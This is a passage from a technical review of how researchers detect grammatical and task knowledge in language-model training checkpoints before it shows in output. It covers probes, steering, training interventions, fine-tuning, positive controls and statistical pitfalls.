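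Let Z be the correct task, R the last hidden state, S the logits of the 25 tasks, and Ẑ the task with the highest logit. The model computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z. In terms of the uncertainty that remains about Z,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

If a probe is more accurate than the model's answers, the representation R contains more information than the answer Ẑ. That information may already be missing from the scores S, or S may contain it and only the final choice of Ẑ discards it.

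Ravulapalli and Chadha give an example with two equally common labels:

| Correct label | Score for label 0 | Score for label 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever the label is 1. A probe on its hidden state could get all of those cases right, but so could anyone who looked at the score for label 1, which is −1 in those cases and −2 in the others. The entropy of the label is 1 bit given the model's answer, H(Z | Ẑ), and zero given its scores, H(Z | S).

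The point is stronger for the whole vocabulary, because the full set of logits normally determines the last hidden state. Let W be the readout, with one row per token, so that z = Wy. W has full column rank if every nonzero y gives at least one token a nonzero logit. In that case WᵀW has an inverse, and

Wᵀz = WᵀWy, so y = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀz

Pythia-1B's readout matrix has about 50,000 rows and 2,048 columns. A random matrix of that shape almost surely has full column rank, and an experimenter can check whether the trained readout does too by computing its smallest singular value. If it does, any linear probe on y has an equivalent linear probe on the logits, apart from rounding error.

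To see what this means for agreement, suppose the readout rows are (1, 0) for "the", (0, 1) for "are" and (0, 0) for "is", and the state is (1, 0.5) after a plural subject and (−1, 0.5) after a singular one.

| Subject | Logit of "the" | Logit of "are" | Logit of "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Singular | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A model can always prefer "are" to "is" while its logit for "the" still depends on the subject's number. Similarly, if Pythia-6.9B's readout has full column rank at step 512, the subject's number affects some combination of the logits, just not the difference between "are" and "is". "Hidden" information at the last layer is therefore preserved by the readout, but lies along a direction that doesn't affect the verb comparison. Information in a middle layer may never reach the readout, because the layers above can discard it.

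Twenty-five logits can't determine a state of 2,048 numbers, so information could be lost between R and S in the binding task. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested for this in Pythia-1.4B by training one decoder on the last hidden state and another on the 25 logits. On the 193 test prompts that the final model got wrong, the decoders' average losses differed by only 0.007 nats, well within the margin of error. The state decoder was right 14.0% of the time and the logit decoder 18.1%. The test found no sign that the logits lack information that the state contains.

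The test is weak, though, because both decoders did about as well as guessing among the six listed tasks. They had only 20 training examples per task, and the test prompts used new wording. At step 1,000 the logit decoder's loss was 1.8 nats lower than the state decoder's, but both were close to 4% accuracy, so the state decoder was probably just more confident in its wrong guesses.

A separate test on six finished models gives some support. The models had to follow a variable's value through a Python program, and a probe often recovered the right value when the model's answer was wrong. But the probe did not beat the model's logits in any of the six.

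### Repairing wrong answers by steering

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tried to correct Pythia's wrong answers. At one layer, they added a vector half as long as the hidden state, pointing from the task the model had chosen toward a target task. The target was either the correct task or the probe's answer. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length. The table gives the number of wrong answers that became right.

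| Model and step | Wrong answers | Correct target | Probe's target | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, step 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 1.4B, step 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 1.4B, step 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |
| 6.9B, step 1,000 | 221 | 29 | 18 | 5 |
| 6.9B, step 8,000 | 214 | 98 | 35 | 7 |
| 6.9B, step 143,000 | 182 | 159 | 100 | 15 |

In the 1.4B model at step 1,000, a push toward the correct answer did little more than a random push. By step 8,000, the push toward the correct answer repaired 80% of the errors, so the later layers could already turn it into the right word. The experimenters supplied the answer, so this doesn't show that the model had worked it out.

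Steering toward the probe's answer is a better test of what the model contains, because the probe isn't given the answer to a test prompt. At step 8,000 it repaired only 19% of the errors, 61 points less than steering toward the correct answer. The two edits are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have chosen the wrong target for at least 61% of the errors. By the end of training, repairs with the correct target had risen by only 9 points, while repairs with the probe's target had risen by 45. Better targets probably account for most of that 45-point rise, although Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that their saved totals can't confirm this. In the 6.9B model both figures rose a lot, so greater sensitivity to steering may have contributed there.

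Counting only the wrong answers that steering corrects also leaves out the right answers it spoils. At step 8,000, steering toward the probe's answer lowered the 1.4B model's accuracy on all prompts from 25.5% to 23.8%, so it spoiled more answers than it corrected. At the end of training, steering raised accuracy from 32.3% to 75.3%.

The timing gives little support to the idea that the model contains the answer long before its output improves. In a second implementation covering every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no clear difference in when the probe's accuracy and the model's own accuracy began to rise. However, they couldn't tell when the probe's rise began, because it was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint. The reliable difference was in how far each rose. The probe's accuracy went from 26.1% to 97.2%, while the model's own accuracy reached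 61.0%.

### A probe direction that hardly moves the output

The other September 2026 study, *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026), makes the bolder claim that information becomes readable in a model before it can affect the output. Xun tested six Pythia sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The four task families include prompts with distracting cues and prompts whose answer goes against what the model would normally predict.

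Scores are AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.990 at every model size from step 1,000 onwards. The models' own scores improved much more slowly, rising in the 12B model from 0.524 at step 1,000 to 0.909 at the end of training.

Xun then added the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, to the hidden states. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, z was between −2 and 2, so adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one might.

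The study has no untrained baseline, which seriously weakens the claim that readability came first. Its first checkpoint had already trained on about 2 billion tokens, and by then the probes were at their ceiling, even in the smallest model. Probes on an untrained network might score just as high if the wording of the prompts reveals the property. In He and colleagues' test with two names, a probe reached 92.8% at step 0, before any training. If something similar happened here, the early probe scores would not be evidence of what the model had learned from training.

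Xun also reports that readability came first in all 11 "pattern-1" units (a unit is one model, checkpoint and task family). This count adds very little, because the study defines pattern-1 units as those whose milestones occur in the expected order, and they make up a small part of the 192 units tested.

Xun defends the single-direction edit as the simplest test of whether a direction that is good for reading the property is also good for changing the output. It is a fair test of that, but the steering result can't show that the models ignore the property, since a probe may settle on a direction that is good only for reading, like (1, −1) in the noisy example.

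The edits also had tiny effects, averaging at most 0.016 logits at length 1, which changes the odds between two answers by less than 2%. In the final 12B model, the hidden state's component along the probe's direction was typically 2.16. If the other 5,119 directions were about equally active, the whole state would be about 155 long, and an edit of length 1 would change it by less than 1%. Ravulapalli and Chadha's edits were half as long as the state, and they repaired many errors in Pythia-6.9B, one of the models Xun tested. Small edits alone don't explain a low z, because the random edits were equally small, but a network may respond to large edits in ways that small ones don't reveal. Xun reports flat effects at every strength tested but doesn't list the strengths.

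The word "null" doesn't fit the results at the earliest checkpoints very well. All 12 values of z at steps 1,000 and 2,000 are negative, and four are below −2. If each sign were an independent coin flip, all 12 would be negative about once in 4,096 tries. The results aren't independent, since they share tasks and methods, but the pattern suggests that the probe's direction affected the early models by pushing them away from the answer. The only significant positive result, a z of 2.49 in the 12B model at step 8,000, is much less convincing, because about two of 48 results would fall outside ±2 by chance.

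Xun fixed the decision rules in advance and reports that the results were inconclusive for both main hypotheses about timing. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction. Both September studies are preprints, and other researchers have had little time to check them.

### Training a model without syntactic attention

Amnesic probing and steering alter a checkpoint after training. Chen and colleagues instead changed the training, to see whether a model would still learn grammar if it didn't develop a particular internal structure.

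The structure is syntactic attention, in which individual attention heads in BERT link grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. For each type of relation, Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the head that best identified the related word. This accuracy jumped early in training, during a steep drop in prediction error between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The sharpest improvement on BLiMP came shortly afterwards. The two jumps came in this order in all three training runs, and both remained when Chen and colleagues replaced accuracy with measures that have no threshold.

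They then added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between related words)

A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows the averages over three runs for each setting.

| Syntactic attention | BLiMP, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 | Prediction loss, step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 74% | 75% | 1.77 |
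| Suppressed throughout | 67% | 62% | 2.02 |
| Promoted throughout | 74% | 77% | 2.39 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 75% | 76% | 1.75 |

Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention in BERT for different lengths of time to shift when it started, and the jump on BLiMP still came after that start. Suppression also lowered BLiMP scores, which is good evidence that syntactic attention, or something closely tied to it, helps BERT learn grammar.

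Chen and colleagues call the structure "necessary", which is too strong. Models trained with it suppressed still scored well above 50%, and the paper accepts that a model eventually represents some of what it has lost in other ways. Stronger syntactic attention didn't reliably go with better grammar either. Promoting it made no difference to BLiMP scores at step 100,000, and across 25 separately trained BERT models its strength didn't correlate with BLiMP scores.

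Some of the damage from the penalty could also come from losing local context rather than syntax. Grammatically related words are often next to each other, and the suppressed models paid less attention to nearby words in general. A useful control would penalise attention between equally close words that aren't grammatically related.

### Following features across checkpoints

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked for the features that affect agreement at different stages of training. They used crosscoders, which extend sparse autoencoders to several checkpoints at once. Separate autoencoders would give each checkpoint its own list of features, with no easy way to match them. A crosscoder learns one shared list, f, from the hidden states x_c of all the checkpoints, and reconstructs each checkpoint's state from it:

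f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b)

x̂_c = D_c f + b_c

Each checkpoint c has its own matrices E_c and D_c, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises many active features. Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layer of 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM.

To measure whether a feature matters, they considered what would happen if it were set to zero:

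m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

effect = m after zeroing the feature − m before

A positive effect means the feature supports the correct verb. Zeroing thousands of features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of a feature's total effect, ignoring the signs of the effects. In a comparison of two checkpoints, a share of 0.5 means the feature matters equally to both.

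The Pythia analysis used checkpoints from roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. Agreement accuracy was near chance at step 64 and above 90% by step 2,000. At step 512, many of the important features responded to particular words or word endings, such as "woman" or the "-ists" in "capitalists". By step 2,000, there were features for plural nouns in general and for plural nouns that refer to people. New features, including one for prepositions, kept appearing after accuracy levelled off. OLMo showed a similar shift. In BLOOM, some early features worked in only one language, while later ones, such as a detector for words like "who" and "que", worked in several.

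Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates for Pythia and OLMo by zeroing the ten most important features for each of four agreement tests, one at a time. The ratio of each removal's effects on the verb scores at two checkpoints closely matched the estimated shares, with average rank correlations of 0.945 and 0.952. They report no such check for BLOOM. The ablations support the claim that particular features matter more at one checkpoint than at another, but they don't show what the features represent. The researchers judged that by reading the texts that activated each feature most, and many features had no clear interpretation. The crosscoders also missed part of each state. Replacing the final Pythia model's middle-layer states with reconstructions from the three-checkpoint crosscoder raised its prediction loss by 0.54 nats.

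The earliest comparison is the most relevant to models that can't write yet. A feature for the noun "people" had a share of 0.53 at step 512 and 0.47 at step 64, and one for "men" had a similar split. Both were among the most important features for agreement, so the estimates suggest that information about these nouns was already affecting the verb scores at step 64, when the model still chose the right verb only about half the time. This is evidence that the model used the information before its output reliably showed it, but not that it had learned sentence structure, since "people are" is also a common word pair.

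## Drawing out ability with easier tasks and brief fine-tuning

An experimenter can also change the test and leave the network's hidden states alone. A checkpoint may fail a grammar question because it can't follow questions, and then pass a simpler test of the same grammar. If no simpler test works, the experimenter can train the checkpoint briefly on the task and see how quickly it improves. Both methods look for elicitable ability, but either could give the checkpoint an ability it didn't already have.

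### Asking a model and measuring it

Developmental psychologists call this kind of obstacle a task demand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe it as a feature of a task that creates difficulties unrelated to the ability the researcher wants to measure. For example, infants of six to nine months look at objects that someone names before they can talk, so a test that required speech would miss their understanding of those words. Reducing task demands is different from making the task easier. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, while putting the same sums in a story adds a demand, because the reader has to extract them first.

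Hu and Levy compared direct and prompted tests of language models in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. A direct test of subject-verb agreement compares the probabilities a model gives "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A prompted test quotes those words and asks what word is most likely to come next. A model that handled the question perfectly would give each verb the same probability in both tests.

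The tests covered six finished models: three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked at least as well as prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. On grammar, models that beat chance did better when asked to pick between two sentences by answering "1" or "2" than when asked to judge one sentence with "Yes" or "No".

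Measuring probabilities directly can also place extra demands on a model. On Mandarin sentence pairs, GPT-3.5 scored about 60% with direct probabilities and about 80% with prompts. Hu and Levy suggest that a model built mainly for English may struggle to score a Chinese sentence with nothing before it, and that the prompt helps by supplying some Chinese. An early checkpoint might also do better on English pairs that follow a line or two of ordinary English. An experimenter can check this by running the pairs with and without the added text.

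### Do less-trained models lose more?

Hu and Frank tested whether task demands hurt weaker models more. They used 13 finished models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and 10 checkpoints of OLMo 7B. One comparison was between writing an answer and choosing from a list, and the other was between answering a question about language and direct measurement. For tasks scored by accuracy, they defined the demand gap as a difference in log odds:

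gap = ln[a_low / (1 − a_low)] − ln[a_high / (1 − a_high)]

where a_low is accuracy on the version with low demands and a_high is accuracy on the version with high demands.

The gap generally shrank as models grew, though in Pythia it stayed roughly the same. Pythia and OLMo models of every size did little better than chance when prompted on grammar, so the evidence for a shrinking gap on grammar comes from other model families and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

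The checkpoint results support the same conclusion. On a task of continuing digit patterns, OLMo 7B's accuracy rose faster early in training when it chose the answer from a list than when it had to write it. The log-probability it gave the last word of a passage soon levelled off at a high value when measured directly, but kept rising when measured under a question prompt. Hu and Frank didn't test grammar across checkpoints, because even the finished OLMo 7B did badly when asked which of two sentences was more grammatical.

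Lucky guesses could explain part of the gap between writing and choosing. Suppose a model that has learned nothing picks the right one of two answers 50% of the time and writes the right answer 1% of the time. Its gap in log-odds is 0 − (−4.6) = 4.6. A capable model that picks the right answer 90% of the time and writes it 70% of the time has a gap of 2.2 − 0.85 = 1.35. The first model has the larger gap even though it has no hidden ability. The grammar comparison avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% under both methods.

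The gap also can't keep growing at earlier and earlier checkpoints, because an untrained model scores about 50% on balanced grammar pairs with either method and so has no gap. The gap must therefore open during training, and Hu and Frank's results don't show whether a checkpoint that still writes gibberish comes before or after the gap opens.

### Hidden ability in an image generator

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, make the stronger claim that a model can acquire an ability well before ordinary prompts bring it out. They trained small diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, to draw circles. Each model received a vector, h, that specified the colour and size. The training images showed large red, large blue and small red circles, and the test was to draw a small blue circle, a combination not in the training images.

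They followed each model's progress in what they call concept space, a graph with one axis for each concept. A separate classifier judges whether the generated images have the right colour and the right size, and the two results give the model's position at that checkpoint. How fast a model learns a concept depends on its "concept signal":

σ_i = |∂G(z) / ∂z_i|

Here G turns a list of concept values, z, into an image, so σ_i measures how much the image changes when concept i changes. When Park and colleagues increased the contrast between red and blue, models learned colour sooner. When the size difference was the stronger signal, a model's path through concept space for the request "small blue circle" first moved towards small circles of the wrong colour, then turned sharply towards small blue ones.

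Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already control colour and size separately at that turn. To test this, they changed the vector inside the model:

h_new = h + αh_blue − βh_large

They tried four values each of α and β. They also tried "overprompting", or asking for a more extreme blue than any in training. Both methods produced small blue circles from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs succeeded only at about step 8,000 and others never did.

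The overprompting results involve some selection, because Park and colleagues report the best of five colour settings. One of the five is the ordinary prompt, so the reported accuracy cannot be lower than the accuracy with that prompt. But neither method worked much before step 6,000. If a strong push towards blue were enough to produce a small blue circle, it should have worked earlier too, so the model itself must have changed.

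Park and colleagues also ran a test similar to the readout swaps in Pythia, but at the input end. They replaced the part of earlier checkpoints that processes h with the same part from the final model. In some runs, the modified checkpoints began to draw the right circle at about the step where the other interventions began to work. In other runs the swap didn't help, so a poor match between the prompt and the rest of the network explains only some of the delays.

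They found a longer delay with photographs of celebrities. A model trained without any pictures of women in hats didn't learn to generate them from ordinary prompts in 2 million steps, but intervening on its internal vectors produced them from around step 500,000.

### How far the image result carries to language

Park and colleagues suggest that generative models in general have hidden abilities of this kind, though they acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from simple artificial data. Their result shows that a model can have an ability before its ordinary behaviour reveals it, but it provides little evidence about how common such delays are in language models or how long they last.

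The image model had much less to work out than a language model does, because it received colour and size as separate numbers. A language model has to infer from text which noun is the subject and whether it is singular or plural. The image model also drew a recognisable circle, but with the wrong features because it didn't respond properly to its input, whereas a checkpoint that writes "the the the" can't yet produce text like its training data.

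The experimenters also needed to know the right answer, since they pushed the model towards "blue" and away from "large". The steering tests on Pythia showed that pushing a model towards a known correct answer can repair far more errors than pushing it towards an answer decoded from its own states. A closer test for language would change only the network's internal representation of the subject's number and check whether the verb changes in sentence types the checkpoint usually gets wrong.

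### Fine-tuning a parser at each checkpoint

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. It is useful when a checkpoint fails a task in every format, but it changes the weights, so the model that passes the test is no longer quite the original checkpoint.

Matsuda and Asahara, in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, tried to limit this change with a method they call LoRA probing. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product adds a correction:

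W_new = W + BA

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, B could have 8 columns and A could have 8 rows. Training then adjusts 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In OLMo-2-7B, Matsuda and Asahara trained 20 million parameters, or about 0.3% of the model's total.

Researchers fine-tuned each of 24 checkpoints to write out the grammatical structure of sentences in 33 languages. The prompt contains a sentence and a numbered list of its words. The model first writes each word's part of speech, then adds the number of the word it depends on and the type of link. For "I'm just speculating now", the line for "I" should read "1 PRON 4 nsubj", meaning that word 1 is a pronoun and the subject of word 4, "speculating". A program then compares these lines with an expert analysis.

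The clearest result for an early checkpoint is for token recall, the share of listed words that the output correctly accounts for. It passed 90% in every language within 1,000 to 2,000 steps, or about 4 to 8 billion tokens. Matsuda and Asahara conclude that their method can reveal syntactic structure from very early in training. But token recall measures format, so a model that wrote the right number of lines and called every word a noun would do well on it.

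Matsuda and Asahara plot the accuracy of the grammatical analysis at each checkpoint. In English, the fine-tuned checkpoints first learned to label subjects, simple modifiers and the main word of the sentence, then objects, and later most links between clauses. Indirect objects and clauses that act as subjects came late, and their scores fluctuated. The English test set has only 71 indirect objects and 25 such clauses, so some of the fluctuation is probably noise.

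The table gives percentage scores for the finished OLMo-2-7B after fine-tuning. A labelled link counts as correct only if both the link and its type are right.

| Language | Parts of speech | Links | Labelled links |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0 | 94.2 | 92.4 |
| French | 98.5 | 94.5 | 92.8 |
| Czech | 99.1 | 93.9 | 92.1 |
| Japanese | 98.2 | 93.1 | 91.5 |
| Lithuanian | 91.8 | 71.6 | 64.9 |
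| Average of 33 | 97.3 | 89.6 | 86.4 |

The Czech and Japanese scores are so high that they are not straightforward evidence of what the model learned before fine-tuning. Most of its original training data had passed a filter for English, so it had seen very little of either language. Either it could apply structure learned from English and traces of other languages, or it learned a lot during fine-tuning. The fine-tuning was not brief, as the model went through roughly 300,000 to 600,000 labelled words in each language.

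The original training still mattered. With the same Lithuanian examples, Gemma-2-9B got 84.9% of labelled links right, 20 points more than OLMo. Every OLMo checkpoint received the same fine-tuning for a given language, so a consistent rise between checkpoints must come from the training between them. This makes the rise better evidence than the score at any one checkpoint. The curves start at around step 1,000, so they don't show how well random weights would do after the same fine-tuning.

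### Predicting abilities that haven't appeared yet

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to predict whether more capable models would succeed at a task on which current models do no better than guessing when the prompt includes a few examples. With fine-tuning on the task, success appears in less capable models than it otherwise would. The researchers fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data and fitted a curve, which they call an emergence law, to predict when the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

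They tested the method on four benchmarks where larger models had already shown the ability, including GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and CoLA (grammatical judgment). In some cases, they accurately predicted the success of models trained with up to four times as much compute.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to checkpoints, fine-tuning copies of an early one to predict when the ability will appear in the original training run. But an accurate forecast doesn't show that the early checkpoint already had the ability. The forecast would be just as accurate if the checkpoint were only close to learning the skill, because fine-tuning might then teach it quickly.

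### Teaching or revealing

The main objection to using fine-tuning as a test is that it may teach the ability it is meant to reveal. The same objection applies to probes that memorise words, but it is more serious for fine-tuning, which can change what every layer computes.

The content of the fine-tuning examples matters. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), which studies image models, one semantic score rose from 29.9 to 44.6 with one kind of structured supervision, but only to 32.2 with names alone. If fine-tuning only uncovered a fixed ability, the choice of supervision should matter less.

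*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to match medical terms with their identifier codes. The model learned a pair more accurately if it already had some latent knowledge of it, and sooner if that knowledge was stronger. So learning speed can be evidence of latent knowledge, at least for isolated facts. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops a formal framework for distinguishing fine-tuning that teaches an ability from fine-tuning that elicits an existing one, but ordinary learning curves can also provide useful evidence with the right controls.

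The most important control is to give the same fine-tuning to the model at step 0. LoRA would make this comparison unfair, since the random layers would stay frozen and the small added matrices could do little to compensate. It is better to update all the weights in both the checkpoint and the step-0 model, and to choose the best learning rate for each. The experimenter should measure accuracy after different numbers of examples because, as with probes, final accuracy can hide how many examples each model needed.

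The test should also include constructions that never appear in the fine-tuning data. After training on sentences like "The farmer near the parents smiles", a model may have learned only to make the verb agree with the first noun. In "The bankers knew the officer smiles", such a model would wrongly choose "smile" to agree with "bankers".

### Fifty examples against five thousand

Suppose an experimenter fine-tunes an early checkpoint and a randomly initialised copy on agreement, and gets these invented results:

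| Fine-tuning examples | Checkpoint | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 51% |
| 500 | 95% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 97% | 90% |

The checkpoint reaches 90% with a hundredth of the examples the other model needs. Both models saw the same first 50 examples, so those examples alone can't explain the difference. If the result holds with other random starting weights and other sets of 50 examples, the checkpoint's earlier training helped it learn the task.

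However, the checkpoint may have a head start on any task, because trained weights may be easier to adjust than random ones. To test this, the experimenter can fine-tune fresh copies of both models on a made-up rule, such as making the verb agree with the nearest noun. If the checkpoint learns that rule as quickly as it learned agreement with the subject, its advantage isn't specific to subjects.

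The checkpoint's faster learning could also come from its word vectors alone, because they may already be similar for plural nouns. As with probes, the experimenter can check this by keeping the checkpoint's word vectors and randomising the layers above them. If that model needs thousands of examples where the checkpoint needed about 50, the checkpoint's layers also contributed. Testing on nouns absent from the fine-tuning data wouldn't replace this control, because the fully random model might never get past 50% on words it had not seen.

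Even if the checkpoint has a head start in its layers, it may not have connected the subject to the verb before fine-tuning. It may have carried the subject's number to the verb's position without using it, and 50 examples could then be enough to make the connection. Measuring the difference score D before any fine-tuning would help to settle this. If D is reliably positive across many nouns and the usual controls rule out word pairs as the explanation, the connection already existed and fine-tuning strengthened it. If D is near zero, the 50 examples may have created the connection.

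## What a negative result shows, and how checkpoint experiments go wrong

An early checkpoint can fail every test described so far and still contain information about a sentence's subject. A failed test shows only that one method, applied to one set of examples, didn't find the information.

### Why a probe can miss information

A linear probe can't find information stored in a nonlinear form. Suppose two coordinates of a hidden state have the same sign after a plural subject, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and opposite signs after a singular one, (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Together they determine the subject's number exactly. But if all four states are equally common, the best weights for a logistic regression are all zero, so it can only guess. A small neural network could score 100%. In a middle layer, the model could still use this information, because the layers above aren't linear. At the last layer,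 a linear probe's failure is stronger evidence that the model can't use the information, because the model also compares "are" with "is" linearly.

The information may also be at another layer or token position. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's binding test on the finished Pythia-1.4B, a probe on the last layer recovered the correct task about 38% of the time, and a probe on the best layer scored 32 points higher. If attention copies the subject's number to the verb's position only in the upper layers, a probe at that position in a lower layer will fail even if the model always picks the right verb.

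Finally, the probe may have too few training examples to learn a pattern that is there. Plotting its accuracy against the number of examples can reveal this. If accuracy is still rising at the largest number, the negative result is probably due to the probe rather than the checkpoint.

### Positive controls

A positive control tests an instrument on something the experimenter already knows is present. Unless the instrument passes this test first, its failure to detect a competence in the real experiment is weak evidence that the competence is absent.

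*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows what can happen without one. The study tested whether Gemma-4-31B, while choosing between two paths through a network of arbitrarily labeled states described in text, also represents where the rejected path leads. A probe was used to identify the second state on the rejected path from six candidates, and its answers counted as correct only if they were right for both versions of a paired problem. It scored 2.0% on 293 pairs, when guessing would give about 2.8%. A baseline that used only the model's choice and seven features of the text scored 19.5%.

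The failure was uninformative because the probe couldn't reliably identify even states printed in the prompt, such as the first one on the chosen path, using its fixed, out-of-context vector for each label. Simple linear probes decoded the same model's choice of path with 97% to 100% accuracy, so its hidden states were readable.

Sion then redesigned the experiment. The new problems came in pairs that differed in which of two states on the rejected path led to a reward, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. As a positive control, the probe had to identify the first state on the chosen path from 12 candidates, with a required accuracy of 80% that Sion set beforehand.

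| Attempt | Positive control | Rejected path | What the second figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 56 | 39.9% | 47.9% | Nothing, because the probe is too weak |
| Layer 40, more training data | 88.6% | 52.1% | A working probe found no clear signal |

Much of the improvement came from more training data. The control score rose from 39% with about 220 training problems to 62% with 420 and 75% with 850, and the final attempt used even more problems.

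Even the 52.1% doesn't show that the information is absent. Its 95% range, 48.0% to 55.7%, makes a large effect unlikely for this probe but allows a small one. The score was 70.3% when the prompt gave the changed rules before the labels the probe compared, instead of after them. Sion uses the term "detection–absence asymmetry" for the general principle that failing to detect something limits what one instrument could have missed but doesn't establish that the whole model lacks it.

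A reasonable positive control for a subject-number probe at an early checkpoint is to probe for the number of the nearest noun, at the same position and with the same amount of training data. The experimenter can also run the whole procedure on the final checkpoint, though the signal there may be much stronger than any early one. A stricter control is to plant a signal by adding a small vector to the early checkpoint's hidden states after plural subjects, subtracting it after singular ones, and shrinking it until the probe fails. This gives the smallest linear difference the probe could have found at that layer.

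### Small test sets

Many agreement tests are small enough that chance alone can produce an impressive score or hide a real ability. If a checkpoint guesses on 36 independent items, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 36) ≈ 0.083

and 1.96 standard errors is about 16 percentage points. Its score will therefore fall between roughly 34% and 66% in 95% of tests.

Suppose the experimenter requires 25 correct answers out of 36, or 69%. A checkpoint that is guessing reaches that 1.4% of the time. But a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 60% reaches it only 16% of the time, so the test misses a real effect about five times in six. To detect that effect 80% of the time, the experimenter would need about 200 independent items.

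Studies that probe only a model's wrong answers quickly run short of items. In one test, Ravulapalli and Chadha asked models to predict the output of short programs. They had set a minimum of 40 wrong answers but got between 7 and 12, and they rightly describe the result as an underpowered null.

The assumed chance level can be wrong. Suppose a checkpoint passes a noun only if it picks the right verb after both the singular and plural forms. Two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time. But a checkpoint may always switch verbs when the noun changes, in a direction that is arbitrary for each noun. It then gets both right for half the nouns and both wrong for the rest, so it passes 50% without having learned anything about number. Sion simulated this kind of dependence, and a test against 25% gave a false positive every time. The corrected test scored each problem separately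 against 50% and treated related problems as one unit.

### How a search creates an early onset

Suppose an experimenter probes all 24 layers of a Pythia model at each of its 11 checkpoints up to step 512, on 36 items, and dates the onset to the first checkpoint at which any layer gets 25 right. If the model contains no information about number, and the layers behave independently, the chance of a false success at one checkpoint is

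1 − (1 − 0.0144)^24 ≈ 0.29

The chance of finding an "onset" by step 4 is then about 75%, and by step 512 it is 98%. Real layers aren't independent, since neighbouring ones have similar hidden states, so the true rates are lower. Even so, the more layers the experimenter tries, the earlier the information seems to appear.

Choosing the layer on one set of nouns and testing it on another brings the chance of a false success back to 1.4% per checkpoint. Over 11 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false success is still about 15%. Requiring 27 correct answers instead of 25 cuts that to about 2%, but the test then misses more real effects.

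Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their earlier plots because it had used the layer with the best test accuracy. Sion took a stricter precaution than using separate data, choosing the layer by its score on the positive control so that the choice couldn't favour a particular answer about the rejected path.

### Runs that differ by chance

A result from one training run may not hold for another run of the same design. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) repeated Pythia's training nine times at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each repeat used a new random seed, which changed the starting weights and how the text was divided into batches.

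The broad course of learning was very similar across runs. Probes for seven properties, including parts of speech and dependency relations, began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by about step 10,000. The easier properties in BERT also levelled off near step 10,000, although each Pythia step covers far more text. At least in this comparison, the number of steps predicted the timing much better than the amount of text did.

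Individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared the runs' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between runs, measured by κ, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 63%. Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss, and anyone who tested only one of those would have had an unrepresentative model.

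Some abilities also appear at very different times across training runs. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers, using ten training runs for each model size, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They dated the ability to the point where the correct number became the model's most likely next token. All ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, some earlier than others, but some runs of the smaller models never did. Larger models succeeded earlier on average.

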